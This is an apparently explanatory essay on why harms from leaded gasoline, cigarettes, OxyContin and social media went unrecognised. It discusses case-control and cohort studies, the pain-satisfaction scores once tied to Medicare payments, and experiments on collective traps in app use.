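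*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) found that 58 children with high lead levels scored significantly lower on an IQ test than 100 with low levels, and did worse on tests of attention and speech processing. None of the 39 other variables the researchers checked could explain the differences. Among all 2,146 children whose teeth the team analysed, teachers' reports of problem behaviour increased with lead level.

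An observational study like this can't rule out an unmeasured cause, though the steady rise with dose makes a coincidence less likely. The comparison probably also understated the harm, because later research found that the first few micrograms do the most damage per microgram, so the "low" group was probably harmed too.

In the 1970s, carmakers began switching to engines that ran on unleaded fuel, and leaded gasoline disappeared from US filling stations over the next two decades. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that children's blood lead fell quickly, in line with the lead in the air. The figures below come from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*.

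| Years of birth | Share with more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in early childhood |
|---|---|
| 1951–1955 | 90% |
| 1966–1970 | 100% |
| 1976–1980 | 99% |
| 1981–1985 | 73% |
| 1986–1990 | 37% |
| 2001–2005 | 6% |
| 2011–2015 | 1% |

In 2015, the American threshold for clinical concern was five micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, one-sixteenth of Kehoe's threshold. Lead paint and the solder in food cans also exposed children to lead, so gasoline may not account for the whole decline, though McFarland and colleagues consider it the dominant source of exposure from the 1940s to the late 1980s.

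The same researchers estimated that lead exposure had cut the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. They grouped people by their blood lead in early childhood, multiplied the number in each group by the IQ loss that earlier studies had found at that level, and added the results. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each.

The total is a rough estimate, even though it is given to nine digits. No national blood survey existed before 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier levels from gasoline sales. The total includes lead from every source, so it is too high for gasoline alone. But it leaves out everyone born before 1940 and every harm other than lost IQ. A later study by the same three researchers also linked childhood lead exposure to worse mental health, with the greatest losses among people born from 1965 to 1980, according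 to Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024).

### What the companies could fairly claim

Leaded gasoline did benefit drivers. Kettering expected engines designed for the new fuel to get at least 50% more work from each gallon, at a time when many people feared oil was running out. The Navy considered leaded gasoline its only satisfactory aviation fuel.

The evidence in 1925 was also incomplete. Aub wanted sales halted until the fuel was proved safe, but he said he was not certain that it would poison anyone. Henderson at first wrongly believed that cars would burn undiluted tetraethyl lead. He and the other critics mostly expected recognisable lead poisoning in garage workers and city crowds, rather than a loss of a few IQ points in nearly every child. A reasonable official could have declined to ban the product that year, but the decision to drop the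 follow-up studies that the government's own committee had asked for is much harder to defend.

The companies' other main defence was that they had no alternative. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" that could reduce knock. He knew this was untrue, since Kovarik shows that he had written in a 1922 paper that alcohol and benzene were already known to reduce it. Blending in 10% to 20% alcohol worked as well as lead, and about two dozen industrial countries already used alcohol in motor fuel. A few months after the conference, Howard told Kettering privately that blends with benzol, a fuel made largely of benzene, were "equal or superior" to Ethyl in preventing knock.

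Tetraethyl lead was probably the cheapest option for the companies. Americans were about to burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline in 1925, and treating all of it would have taken roughly 10 million gallons of tetraethyl lead or at least 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol. Alcohol is itself a fuel and would have replaced some of the gasoline, but producing that much would have required an enormous new industry. Benzene, another alternative, is also toxic. Lead was certainly lucrative too, as Midgley had calculated in 1923 that it could earn about $36 million a year.

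Drivers had some choice. One early advertisement offered Ethyl, benzol and plain gasoline from the same seller. Customers could compare the prices and hear whether their engines knocked, but they had no way to compare how each fuel would affect children living along the road.

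## Why did cigarettes seem safe to so many smokers?

Unlike leaded gasoline, which mostly harmed people who had not chosen it, cigarettes killed the people who bought them, who had every reason to notice the harm. Yet Americans smoked more and more for six decades. Lung cancer took decades to appear, and in the meantime nicotine made each cigarette feel beneficial.

### Decades between the cigarettes and the cancer

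The average American adult smoked 54 cigarettes in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, according to *Consumption Data* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That peak is about twelve a day per adult, including nonsmokers. The table below shows consumption and men's lung cancer death rates. The death rates for 1930 and 1990 come from CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999), and the rest come from the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking Prevalence and Lung Cancer Death Rates*.

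| Year | Cigarettes per adult | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 54 | rare |
| 1930 | 1,485 | 4.9 |
| 1950 | 3,552 | 22.2 |
| 1960 | 4,171 | 39.3 |
| 1970 | 3,985 | 55.9 |
| 1980 | 3,849 | 73.3 |
| 1990 | 2,834 | 75.6 |

By 1930 consumption had risen 27-fold, but lung cancer still killed only about five men in 100,000 a year. Most smokers had not smoked long enough to develop it, as happens with any product whose use grows quickly and whose harm appears slowly. Consumption peaked in 1963, and men's lung cancer death rate peaked around 1990, about 27 years later. DNA Learning Center's *Causes, Smoking* puts the lag at about 20 years, and *This is not a pipe*, a note on electronic cigarettes, puts it at about 25.

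Even after decades of smoking, a man could have seen little of the harm among people his age. About 62% of American men born between 1901 and 1910 smoked in 1940. In 1950, when these men were in their forties and most of the smokers had smoked for over 20 years, lung cancer killed about one in 6,000 of all the men in the group each year. A smoker with fifty friends his own age would probably not have known anyone who had died of it. By 1985 the group's lung cancer death rate was 32 times as high, although the share who still smoked had fallen from 59% to 15%.

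### Relief from a problem that cigarettes caused

Smokers often say that a cigarette calms them or helps them concentrate, and they usually do feel better after smoking one. Within hours of her last cigarette, a dependent smoker becomes restless, irritable and distracted. These are symptoms of nicotine withdrawal, which she would not have if she had never smoked, and the next cigarette ends them within minutes.

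Suppose, for illustration, that a smoker's mood was 7 out of 10 before she took up smoking. Now it sinks to 5 between cigarettes and returns to 7 each time she smokes. Twenty times a day she notices an improvement of two points, but she can't compare her new average of about 6 with the 7 she would have had if she had never started. Nicotine probably has some benefits of its own, such as slightly sharper attention, but she can't tell from her own experience how much of the improvement is a real benefit and how much is relief from withdrawal.

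Trying to quit also misleads smokers. For the first days or weeks they feel worse than they did while smoking, and they may reasonably conclude that the cigarettes had been helping.

### Regret among loyal customers

Smokers keep buying cigarettes, but in surveys most say they regret having started. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong, Hammond and colleagues, 2004) reports a telephone survey from late 2002 of over 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. About 90% in each country agreed that if they had to do it over again, they would not have started smoking. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) found that 71.5% of American smokers surveyed in 2014 regretted starting.

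These people were still buying cigarettes, so continued use was poor evidence that they were glad to be smokers. Zuckerberg's argument that unhappy users eventually leave fits smokers poorly. Many do quit, but those who had tried to quit more often, and those who felt more addicted, were also more likely to report regret. Fong and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on some economists' view that people who start smoking and continue are maximising their own welfare.

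Asking smokers about regret probably would not have exposed the danger in 1930, though. The smokers in these surveys had heard decades of health warnings, and those who worried about future damage to their health were more likely to regret smoking. Smokers who had never heard of the link with lung cancer would have had one less reason to regret it.

### Comparing patients with and without cancer

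In England and Wales, recorded lung cancer deaths rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. The epidemiologist Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out to explain the increase. Both smoked, and according to *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005), they initially expected the main causes to be tarred roads and car exhaust.

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) used a case-control study, which compares the past of people who already have a disease with that of similar people who don't. Their interviewers asked 709 lung cancer patients, nearly all in London hospitals, about every stage of their smoking history. For each one, they also interviewed a patient of the same sex and about the same age who didn't have cancer, usually in the same hospital.

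| Men | Had smoked | Had never smoked regularly |
|---|---|---|
| 649 with lung cancer | 647 | 2 (0.3%) |
| 649 without cancer | 622 | 27 (4.2%) |

The table also shows why the link was so hard to see in everyday life. Nearly all the men had smoked, whether or not they had lung cancer. The difference showed up among the 29 men who had never smoked, only two of whom were in the cancer group. A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in a million.

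There were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the cancer patients, and about 23 among the others. The ratio of these numbers is about 14. Because lung cancer is rare, this ratio is close to the relative risk, so the smokers were roughly 14 times as likely as non-smokers to get it.

Researchers following healthy men would have had to wait years for enough of them to fall ill. Doll and Hill finished their interviews in 18 months because they started with patients who were already ill.

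The interviewers usually knew which patients had lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about their smoking. But they had also interviewed 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers had exaggerated the smoking of anyone they thought had the disease, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers too. Instead, their answers resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer.

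The medical student Ernest Wynder and the surgeon Evarts Graham had published a similar American study a few months earlier. According to Doll and Hill's summary, only 1.3% of its 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male hospital patients. Over half of the cancer patients smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19% of the others. Thun puts the study's relative risk at nearly 7, while the non-smoker percentages alone would give about 13, and either figure is too large for bias to explain.

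Case-control studies could have alerted people to the danger much sooner. Researchers in Germany published two, in 1939 and 1943, but few scientists writing in English cited them until much later, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. Even in 1950 many doctors resisted the conclusion that smoking was dangerous, and most of them smoked. Doll later said that the ubiquity of smoking had "dulled the collective sense that tobacco might be a major threat to health".

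### Fifty years of British doctors

Doll and Hill next asked Britain's doctors about their smoking and then tracked their deaths. Doctors were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. In 1951, 34,439 men sent usable replies, and researchers followed them for 50 years.

The estimated danger grew greatly over that time. These annual death rates for doctors aged 70 to 89 come from *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004).

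| | 1950s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 lifelong non-smokers | 80.1 | 39.9 |
| Deaths per 1,000 cigarette smokers | 92.9 | 113.1 |
| Smokers' rate divided by non-smokers' rate | 1.16 | 2.83 |

If smokers die at R times the rate of non-smokers, and smoking causes the whole difference, then smoking causes a fraction 1 − 1/R of smokers' deaths. That fraction was 14% in the 1950s and 65% in the 1990s. An elderly smoker who read the 1950s results would have thought smoking only slightly dangerous.

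Men who were old in the 1950s were born around 1875 and grew up before cigarettes became common. Men who were old in the 1990s were born around 1915, and the smokers among them had typically smoked cigarettes since their youth. The first decade therefore could not show how a lifetime of cigarettes affects people in old age, because hardly anyone that old had smoked them for that long. Studying more doctors would have made the estimate more precise, but it would not have solved this problem.

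Better prevention and treatment also contributed, halving the death rate of elderly non-smokers while smokers gained nothing overall. In their 40-year report, also titled *Mortality in relation to smoking*, Doll, Peto and colleagues (1994) suggested that the men who went on smoking after most of their fellow doctors had quit may also have smoked in a more harmful way. The researchers still concluded that the first 20 years of results had substantially underestimated the danger, and estimated that smoking would eventually kill about half of all regular cigarette smokers. Ten years later, their estimate for smokers among doctors born in the 1920s was about two thirds.

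In 1950, smoking seemed to be linked specifically to lung cancer. After 40 years, smokers had higher death rates from 24 causes, although a few, such as cirrhosis, probably reflected heavier drinking. Lung cancer accounted for less than half of the excess deaths.

Waiting for this evidence was harmful because smokers gain more years of life by quitting earlier. Doctors who quit at about 30 gained roughly ten years compared with those who kept smoking, and those who quit at 60 gained about three.

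### Fisher's common cause

Some critics of the early studies thought that recorded lung cancer deaths had risen only because doctors had become better at diagnosing the disease. Better diagnosis was probably part of the explanation, but recorded deaths from respiratory cancers had risen as fast in the English countryside as in the cities with the best hospitals.

A more serious objection came from Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a geneticist. In the late 1950s he argued that the same genes might make people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer. He pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins, which suggested that genes influence smoking. He also seized on an oddity in Doll and Hill's results, in which 62% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the other smokers. (Fisher was a paid consultant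 to British tobacco manufacturers, which doesn't make his argument wrong.)

Doll and Hill themselves had raised the possibility of a common cause. They had also found that the difference in inhaling disappeared when they compared the cancer patients with all the other patients and allowed for age and sex.

The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered the genetic argument in 1959, in a passage quoted in *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer*. Their point was that a hidden cause would have to be at least as strongly linked to lung cancer as smoking was. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share s of smokers and a share n of non-smokers carry the gene, smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

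(1 + s(k − 1)) / (1 + n(k − 1))

When the gene is more common among smokers, this ratio is always less than both k and s/n. To produce Doll and Hill's figure of 14, the gene would have to raise the risk more than 14-fold and be more than 14 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a gene. The twin data suggested only a modest genetic influence on smoking, which would not be nearly enough to produce that figure.

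Genes also can't easily explain the timing, because they change far too slowly to multiply deaths fifteenfold in 25 years. American women took up smoking later than men, and their lung cancer death rate peaked in 2002, twelve years after the men's, according to the American Cancer Society's *Smoking and lung cancer mortality rate trends in men and women*. Among the British doctors, lung cancer was less common in men who had quit earlier. The genetic theory needs a new assumption to explain each of these results, such as that genes also determine when people quit.

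### What the companies knew and said

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for his employer. He reported that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer, and that animal tests pointed to probable carcinogens in tobacco. Later that year Wynder and Graham reported that painting cigarette tar on mice for an average of 71 weeks gave about half of them tumours.

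In January 1954 most of the large American manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were not harmful to health, and that they would pay for more research. They also appealed to tobacco's long popularity, saying people had enjoyed it for over 300 years. During that time, they said, critics had blamed it for almost every disease and dropped each charge for lack of evidence.

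Smokers in earlier centuries had mostly used pipes and cigars. In the early twentieth century, new blends and ways of curing tobacco made the smoke easier to inhale, and mass production made cigarettes cheap. Doll and Hill's data from 1950 already suggested that pipes were less dangerous than cigarettes. Three centuries of satisfied pipe smokers were therefore weak evidence about the safety of cigarettes, which had been popular for only about 40 years.

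Scientists in the industry became more certain over the decade that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1958 three researchers from British tobacco companies toured the United States to ask experts, including scientists at American cigarette companies, for their views. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed it does.

In the early 1950s, tobacco company scientists probably knew little beyond what a careful reader could learn from the medical journals. The companies were dishonest in telling customers that it was an open question whether smoking was harmful, when their own experts increasingly thought it was settled. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, calls this a strategy of producing scientific uncertainty, and notes that it also helped the companies treat the risks as each smoker's responsibility. The European Environment Agency adds that lawyers and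 executives, rather than scientists, controlled the design and publication of the industry's research on health risks.

American smokers reacted to the bad news at first. Cigarettes per adult fell by 9% between 1952 and 1954. Manufacturers then promoted filters, which were supposed to reduce the tar people inhaled, and by 1958 consumption was higher than before the scare. It kept rising until 1963. The next year, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded from about 7,000 articles that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

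## What happened when patient satisfaction became a measure of pain treatment?

Unlike smokers, patients who took prescription opioids, painkillers related to morphine, had doctors to judge the drugs for them, which should have protected them from harms they couldn't perceive. But from the mid-1990s American doctors came under growing pressure to relieve pain. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, later tied part of hospitals' income to what patients said about their pain treatment, so satisfaction became a target for hospitals as well as evidence of how good the treatment was.

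### Pain as a vital sign

From 1986 the World Health Organization and others rightly warned that doctors were leaving a great deal of pain untreated. In 1995 the American Pain Society recommended treating pain as the "fifth vital sign", so that doctors would ask about it as routinely as they check a patient's pulse. Unlike a pulse, though, pain has to be assessed from what the patient reports. The health system for US veterans made pain screening mandatory and added pain questions to its satisfaction surveys, according to *Pills and the damage done*. In 2001 the main body that accredits American hospitals introduced pain standards.

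The drug company Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in January 1996, early in this campaign. Each pill released oxycodone, an opioid about twice as potent as morphine, over 12 hours, so patients could sleep through the night. The sales figures below come from *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of Congress.

| Year | OxyContin sales | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
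| 1996 | $45 million | 0.3 million |
| 1998 | $286 million | 1.9 million |
| 2000 | $982 million | 5.9 million |
| 2002 | $1,537 million | 7.2 million |

Most of the growth came from patients who didn't have cancer. Their prescriptions rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. Purdue more than doubled its sales force between 1996 and 2000 and told the representatives to focus on doctors who already prescribed many opioids. They earned bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000 a year on top of an average salary of $55,000, according to Van Zee (2009), as cited in *Harmful Marketing*.

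Purdue also gave doctors coupons for a free first prescription, initially for a 30-day supply, and patients redeemed about 34,000 of them. A free trial is a sensible way to find out whether a drug relieves pain, but it is a poor test of whether the drug will be hard to give up.

### A five-sentence letter

Many doctors were reluctant to prescribe opioids for long-term pain because they feared addiction. Purdue told them in promotional videos that fewer than 1% of patients became addicted, a figure that the US Food and Drug Administration said was unsubstantiated. Alpert, Evans and colleagues note in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2021) that the company's marketing relied heavily on a 1980 letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick in the New England Journal of Medicine.

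In their five-sentence letter, Porter and Jick examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients and reported that addiction was rare among the 11,882 who had received at least one dose of an opioid. This was reasonable to report about people in hospital, but these patients had taken opioids during brief stays, and the letter contained no evidence about people who take them at home for months. In terms of the corrected rule of three, the number of patients was large, but the share of any slow harm that had already appeared was close to zero.

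In 2017, Leung and colleagues traced how the letter had been cited. Other authors had cited it 608 times, mostly as evidence that addiction is rare in patients who take opioids, according to Becker in the medical journal BMJ. Most did not mention that the patients were in hospital for short stays, as WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports. One 1998 article, quoted in The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* (2017), said that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". A doctor who read this claim in several journals might have thought several research groups had tested it, when the authors were often repeating one letter. Jick has since said he regrets how people used the letter.

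### What the first weeks could not show

Opioids relieve pain within hours, but their worst effects usually take longer to appear. With regular use the body adapts, so the same dose relieves less pain (tolerance) and stopping makes the patient ill (physical dependence). Some patients also become addicted and seek the drug compulsively despite the harm it does them. A patient who is satisfied after two weeks may be right that the drug helps her pain, but she has learned little about how it will affect her life after a year. By then a dose may also be relieving withdrawal, as a cigarette does for a smoker.

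In 1998 Purdue sent 15,000 doctors a video in which seven patients described how opioids had helped them. Fourteen years later, Fauber and Gabler traced the seven patients for *What Happened to the Poster Children of OxyContin?*

OxyContin at first completely relieved Lauren Cambra's severe back pain, but her doctor later had to double the dose twice. When she lost her job and couldn't afford the $600 a month, she spent days curled on the couch in withdrawal. The next month she bought the pills instead of paying her mortgage, and she eventually lost her home. Johnny Sullivan said in the video that the drug had let him run his construction company again. In a second video a year later, he said "Never a drowsy moment around here" in a slurred voice. His family say he became addicted, and in 2008 he fell asleep at the wheel and died. Another of the seven, Ira Pitchal, was also abusing opioids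 when he died.

Three of the others said that OxyContin had helped them greatly. The last declined to answer questions.

In 1998, the patients in the video who would do well sounded much like those who would not, so their early testimonials revealed little about what would happen to them. Seven patients chosen by an enthusiastic doctor can't show how common either outcome was. The doctor, Alan Spanos, later admitted that nobody knew whether such successes were "one in five, one in 15, one in 100, one in a thousand". Estimates of addiction among patients with long-term pain ranged from 3% to 40%, according to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse.

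### Warnings by 2000

Some people could already see the harm. GAO cites a report that treatment centres and emergency rooms in one area were receiving patients addicted to OxyContin as early as 1999. In 2000, local news media reported addiction and deaths in rural Maine, Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia. At one West Virginia clinic, up to half of the roughly 300 patients admitted that year needed treatment for OxyContin addiction.

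Many of those harmed had never had a prescription, so even an honest survey of pain patients would have missed them. People had discovered that crushing the pill released all the oxycodone at once, and in parts of Kentucky a tablet that cost a patient $2 could sell for $25 on the street.

National monitoring was also badly suited to finding the problem. The main federal system for tracking drug-related emergencies collected emergency room data from 21 metropolitan areas, so it couldn't produce estimates for the rural areas where the problem started. It usually didn't record the brand of drug, and its figures arrived late.

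Purdue had much better data. It knew how much individual doctors prescribed and had used those figures for marketing since the launch. GAO found that the company did not start using them to look for suspicious prescribing until October 2002, though it did respond to the reports from Maine in 2000 by meeting officials and sending doctors brochures on preventing abuse. In 2007 the company and three executives pleaded guilty to misleading the public about OxyContin. Prosecutors said the company had claimed the drug was less addictive than other painkillers despite warnings from doctors, the media and "members of its own sales force", according to KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma, Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding OxyContin, Fined $634.5M*.

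OxyContin sales rose by 77% in 2000.

### Paying hospitals for satisfied patients

Medicare surveys patients about their hospital stays using a questionnaire called the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). It used to include three questions about pain, reproduced in Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*. Patients said whether they had needed pain medicine, how often their pain was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help with it.

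In October 2012 Medicare began adjusting hospitals' payments partly according to their patient survey scores. By the 2014 fiscal year the survey made up 30% of a hospital's total performance score, according to slides by the survey researcher Hays. Pain was one of about nine topics on the survey, so it directly accounted for a few percent of the total score.

A hospital could raise its pain score by treating pain better, but it might also do so by prescribing stronger drugs than patients needed, and the score did not show which it had done. Developers face the same problem when they train AI systems on users' approval. Because the questions covered only the hospital stay, a patient who went home comfortable and was dependent on opioids six months later counted as a success. Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) found that among Medicare patients who started opioids within a week of leaving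 hospital, 42.5% filled an opioid prescription more than 90 days after discharge, though some of them were no doubt still in pain.

Doctors' groups and members of Congress pressed Medicare to drop the questions. The American Hospital Association (2016) wanted Medicare to keep asking patients about pain and to publish the answers, but to suspend the link to payment. Medicare removed pain from the payment formula in November 2016. It said this was "to eliminate any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe", but that there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions had this effect.

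The replacement questions asked how often staff had talked with patients about their pain and how to treat it. Some people worried that these might also encourage prescribing, and in 2018 Medicare decided to drop them. None of the survey measures that will count towards payment in 2030 is about pain, according to CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP*.

### Did prescribing more opioids raise the scores?

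Two studies found little or no relationship between opioid prescribing and how patients rated their pain treatment. Lee and colleagues found none among 31,481 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals between 2012 and 2014, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Postoperative opioid prescribing and the pain scores* (2017). Jena and colleagues found a small one across 2,512 hospitals. Hospitals at the 75th percentile for these ratings started about 0.9 more patients per hundred on opioids than hospitals at the 25th percentile, compared with an average of about 15 per hundred.

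Hospitals that changed their prescribing provide more useful evidence than comparisons between hospitals, which may reflect other differences. OR Manager reports that when 43 Michigan hospitals adopted prescribing guidelines, they cut the average prescription after common operations from 26 pills to 18, and patients' ratings of their pain and satisfaction didn't change. Patients took only about half the pills anyway. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, also found no change in satisfaction after a New York hospital system cut back, but they had only 25 patients from after the change.

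So hospitals probably had little to gain from overprescribing after surgery. Doctors may not have known that, and a doctor who fears bad ratings can overprescribe even if the extra pills don't improve them. We also can't learn much from these studies about patients with long-term pain, who might react very differently to a refusal.

The payment scheme tied to HCAHPS can't have started the opioid crisis, because it began more than a decade after the first reports from Maine. Sales of prescription opioids had already quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. The earlier campaign to measure pain may have contributed to the crisis.

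### Were satisfied patients more likely to die?

Doctors who disliked satisfaction scores often cited *The Cost of Satisfaction*, published in early 2012 by Fenton, Jerant and colleagues. It used a national survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Patients rated their health care overall and how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them enough time. The researchers then looked at patients' use of health care the following year, and at deaths over an average of 3.9 years in a subgroup of 36,428.

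The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care and 9.1% more on prescription drugs than the least satisfied quarter. They were also 26% more likely to die during the study (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, existing illnesses and previous use of health care.

The difference in mortality is hard to attribute to the sickest patients, who may like their doctors more because they depend on them more, and may also die sooner. When Fenton and colleagues left out patients who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their own health as poor, the difference grew to 44%.

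Yet the effect on deaths is suspiciously large. Brenda Sirovich, in a response quoted in *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, pointed out that it far exceeds the study's other effects, such as a 12% excess in hospital admissions. If too much treatment were killing satisfied patients, we would expect a larger difference in treatment than in deaths, because most extra treatment doesn't kill anyone. Some unmeasured difference between the groups therefore probably explains at least part of the result. According to The PCC, critics also cited studies that linked higher satisfaction with lower death rates in hospital.

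The study is weak evidence that satisfying patients causes more of them to die, and it did not examine opioids separately. But it is a reason not to assume that the most satisfied patients get the best care. In defence of the surveys, Hays rightly notes that patients are the best source on matters they can judge, such as communication and courtesy.

### Five states with stricter forms

If hospital payments came too late to cause the crisis, OxyContin is an obvious alternative explanation. But it arrived everywhere in the country at once, along with new guidelines, new attitudes to pain and economic decline in many towns, so a rise in deaths after 1996 could have come from any of these.

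Alpert and colleagues separated them by comparing states with different prescribing rules. In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy for the doctor, one for the pharmacy and one for a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's focus groups before the launch showed that doctors in states with this rule would hardly ever prescribe OxyContin, and the resulting report advised promoting it only in other states. By 2000, the other states were receiving over 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as these five.

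The researchers compared how much overdose death rates rose in the two groups of states:

effect of OxyContin = rise in the other states − rise in the triplicate states

Subtracting the rise in the triplicate states removes national changes that affected both groups equally. Comparing rises instead of levels removes lasting differences between the states, such as the triplicate states' higher overdose rates before 1996. The remaining difference is the effect of OxyContin, provided the two groups would have continued to follow similar trends without the drug.

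| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people per year in the other states | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

The researchers estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had required triplicate forms when OxyContin launched. The effect kept growing even after 2010, when Purdue made the pill harder to abuse, because many users switched to heroin, which dealers later mixed with fentanyl, a more potent opioid.

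Doctors in the triplicate states prescribed hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the forms didn't cover, almost exactly as much as doctors elsewhere, so they don't seem to have been more cautious about opioids in general. Old habits left by the forms don't explain the difference either. Michigan and Indiana had abolished their forms in 1994, and their overdose deaths then rose about as fast as in states that had never had them. The researchers think Purdue's marketing explains the difference, because the company kept targeting doctors who already prescribed a lot. But they had no state-by-state figures for the early marketing, so they relied here on company documents and on payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016.

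### Patients who needed the drug

Some patients were right to be satisfied. Susan, one of the seven in Purdue's video, had rheumatoid arthritis, had been through more than a dozen operations, and had talked to her husband about suicide because of the pain. Fourteen years later she was still taking OxyContin, at about a tenth of her earlier dose, and her husband said she couldn't function without painkillers. Another of the seven took OxyContin for several years after a car accident, recovered enough to rebuild her strength, and stopped. Edward Covington, a pain specialist, told Fauber and Gabler that limited research suggested about 30% of pain clinic patients might benefit from long-term opioids.

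These patients feared that new restrictions would take away a drug that worked for them. Pain News Network's *Medicare Drops Pain Questions in Patient Survey* reports that policies meant to prevent addiction left many people in pain without opioids and feeling abandoned by the health system. In 2019 the FDA warned of serious harm, including severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide, in dependent patients whose doctors had stopped their opioids suddenly or cut the dose too fast. Refusing to prescribe opioids can be dangerous for someone who has taken them for ten years, even though it carries no risk of withdrawal for a patient who has not started them.

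## Does heavy use of social media show that people are better off with it?

Researchers still disagree about the harms of social media, though hardly anyone now disputes that leaded gasoline, cigarettes and careless opioid prescribing did great harm. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5.2 billion people were using social media in late 2025, typically for more than two hours a day. Someone may keep using an app she wishes had never existed, because being the only one of her friends without it would be worse. This possibility weakens Zuckerberg's argument that people who are unhappy with a product eventually stop using it.

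### The price of leaving alone

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this situation among more than 1,000 American college students. In the summer of 2023 they asked users of TikTok and Instagram to consider four weeks without the app, and put three questions to them:

1. What payment would you need to deactivate your account while everyone else at your university stays?
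2. What payment would you need if we had also asked all the other participating students at your university to leave?
3. Would you rather that all participating students left, including you, or that everyone stayed, and how much is that worth to you?

The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a selected student would receive it if it was at least as high as her stated price. Overstating her price could make her miss an offer she would have liked, and understating it could make her leave for less than the app was worth to her. For the third question, the researchers promised to compensate the other students for leaving, so she didn't have to consider their losses.

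| Average answer, for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | want $55 | want $47 |
| Leaving when peers have also been asked to leave | want $39 | want $37 |
| Everyone on campus leaving | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Answers to the first question alone would suggest that both apps make their users much better off. The survey that valued generative AI at $172 billion a year used a similar question. Users accept less money to leave when their peers may leave too, because an app is less useful with fewer friends on it. When the choice was between everyone leaving and everyone staying, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave.

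It may seem odd that the same students want $55 to leave TikTok and would pay $24 to be rid of it. Let u(1, X) be what the app is worth to a student who uses it when a share X of the others do, and u(0, X) what she gains or loses by staying off it. Both are relative to a campus where nobody uses the app, which counts as zero. For a free app:

value of her own access = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value to her of the app's existence = u(1, X)

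The average user valued TikTok's existence at −$24 and her own access to it at $55. She loses $24 because TikTok exists, but she would lose about $79 if she left and everyone else stayed, so u(0, X) is about −$79. For Instagram, the two losses are $6 and $53. A student is in a product market trap if her own access has a positive value to her and the app's existence has a negative one. She may never leave, even if she is well informed and has perfect self-control, so Zuckerberg's prediction fails for her.

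Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average to get everyone else off it, even more than its users would have. Some non-users may simply have disliked the app, but this does suggest that being left out makes them worse off.

Bursztyn and colleagues found that daily use had a weaker and less certain link with whether students wanted an app to exist than with the payment they wanted for leaving it by themselves. Daily TikTok users wanted $23 more to leave than less frequent users did, and daily Instagram users wanted $14 more.

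### Why the first users differ from later ones

When a social app is new, people lose almost nothing by staying off it, so those who join mostly do so because they like it. As it grows, people lose more by staying off, and some begin to join who would have been happier if nobody had it. The first thousand people to join are therefore better evidence that the app benefits its users than a thousand who join after everyone they know has.

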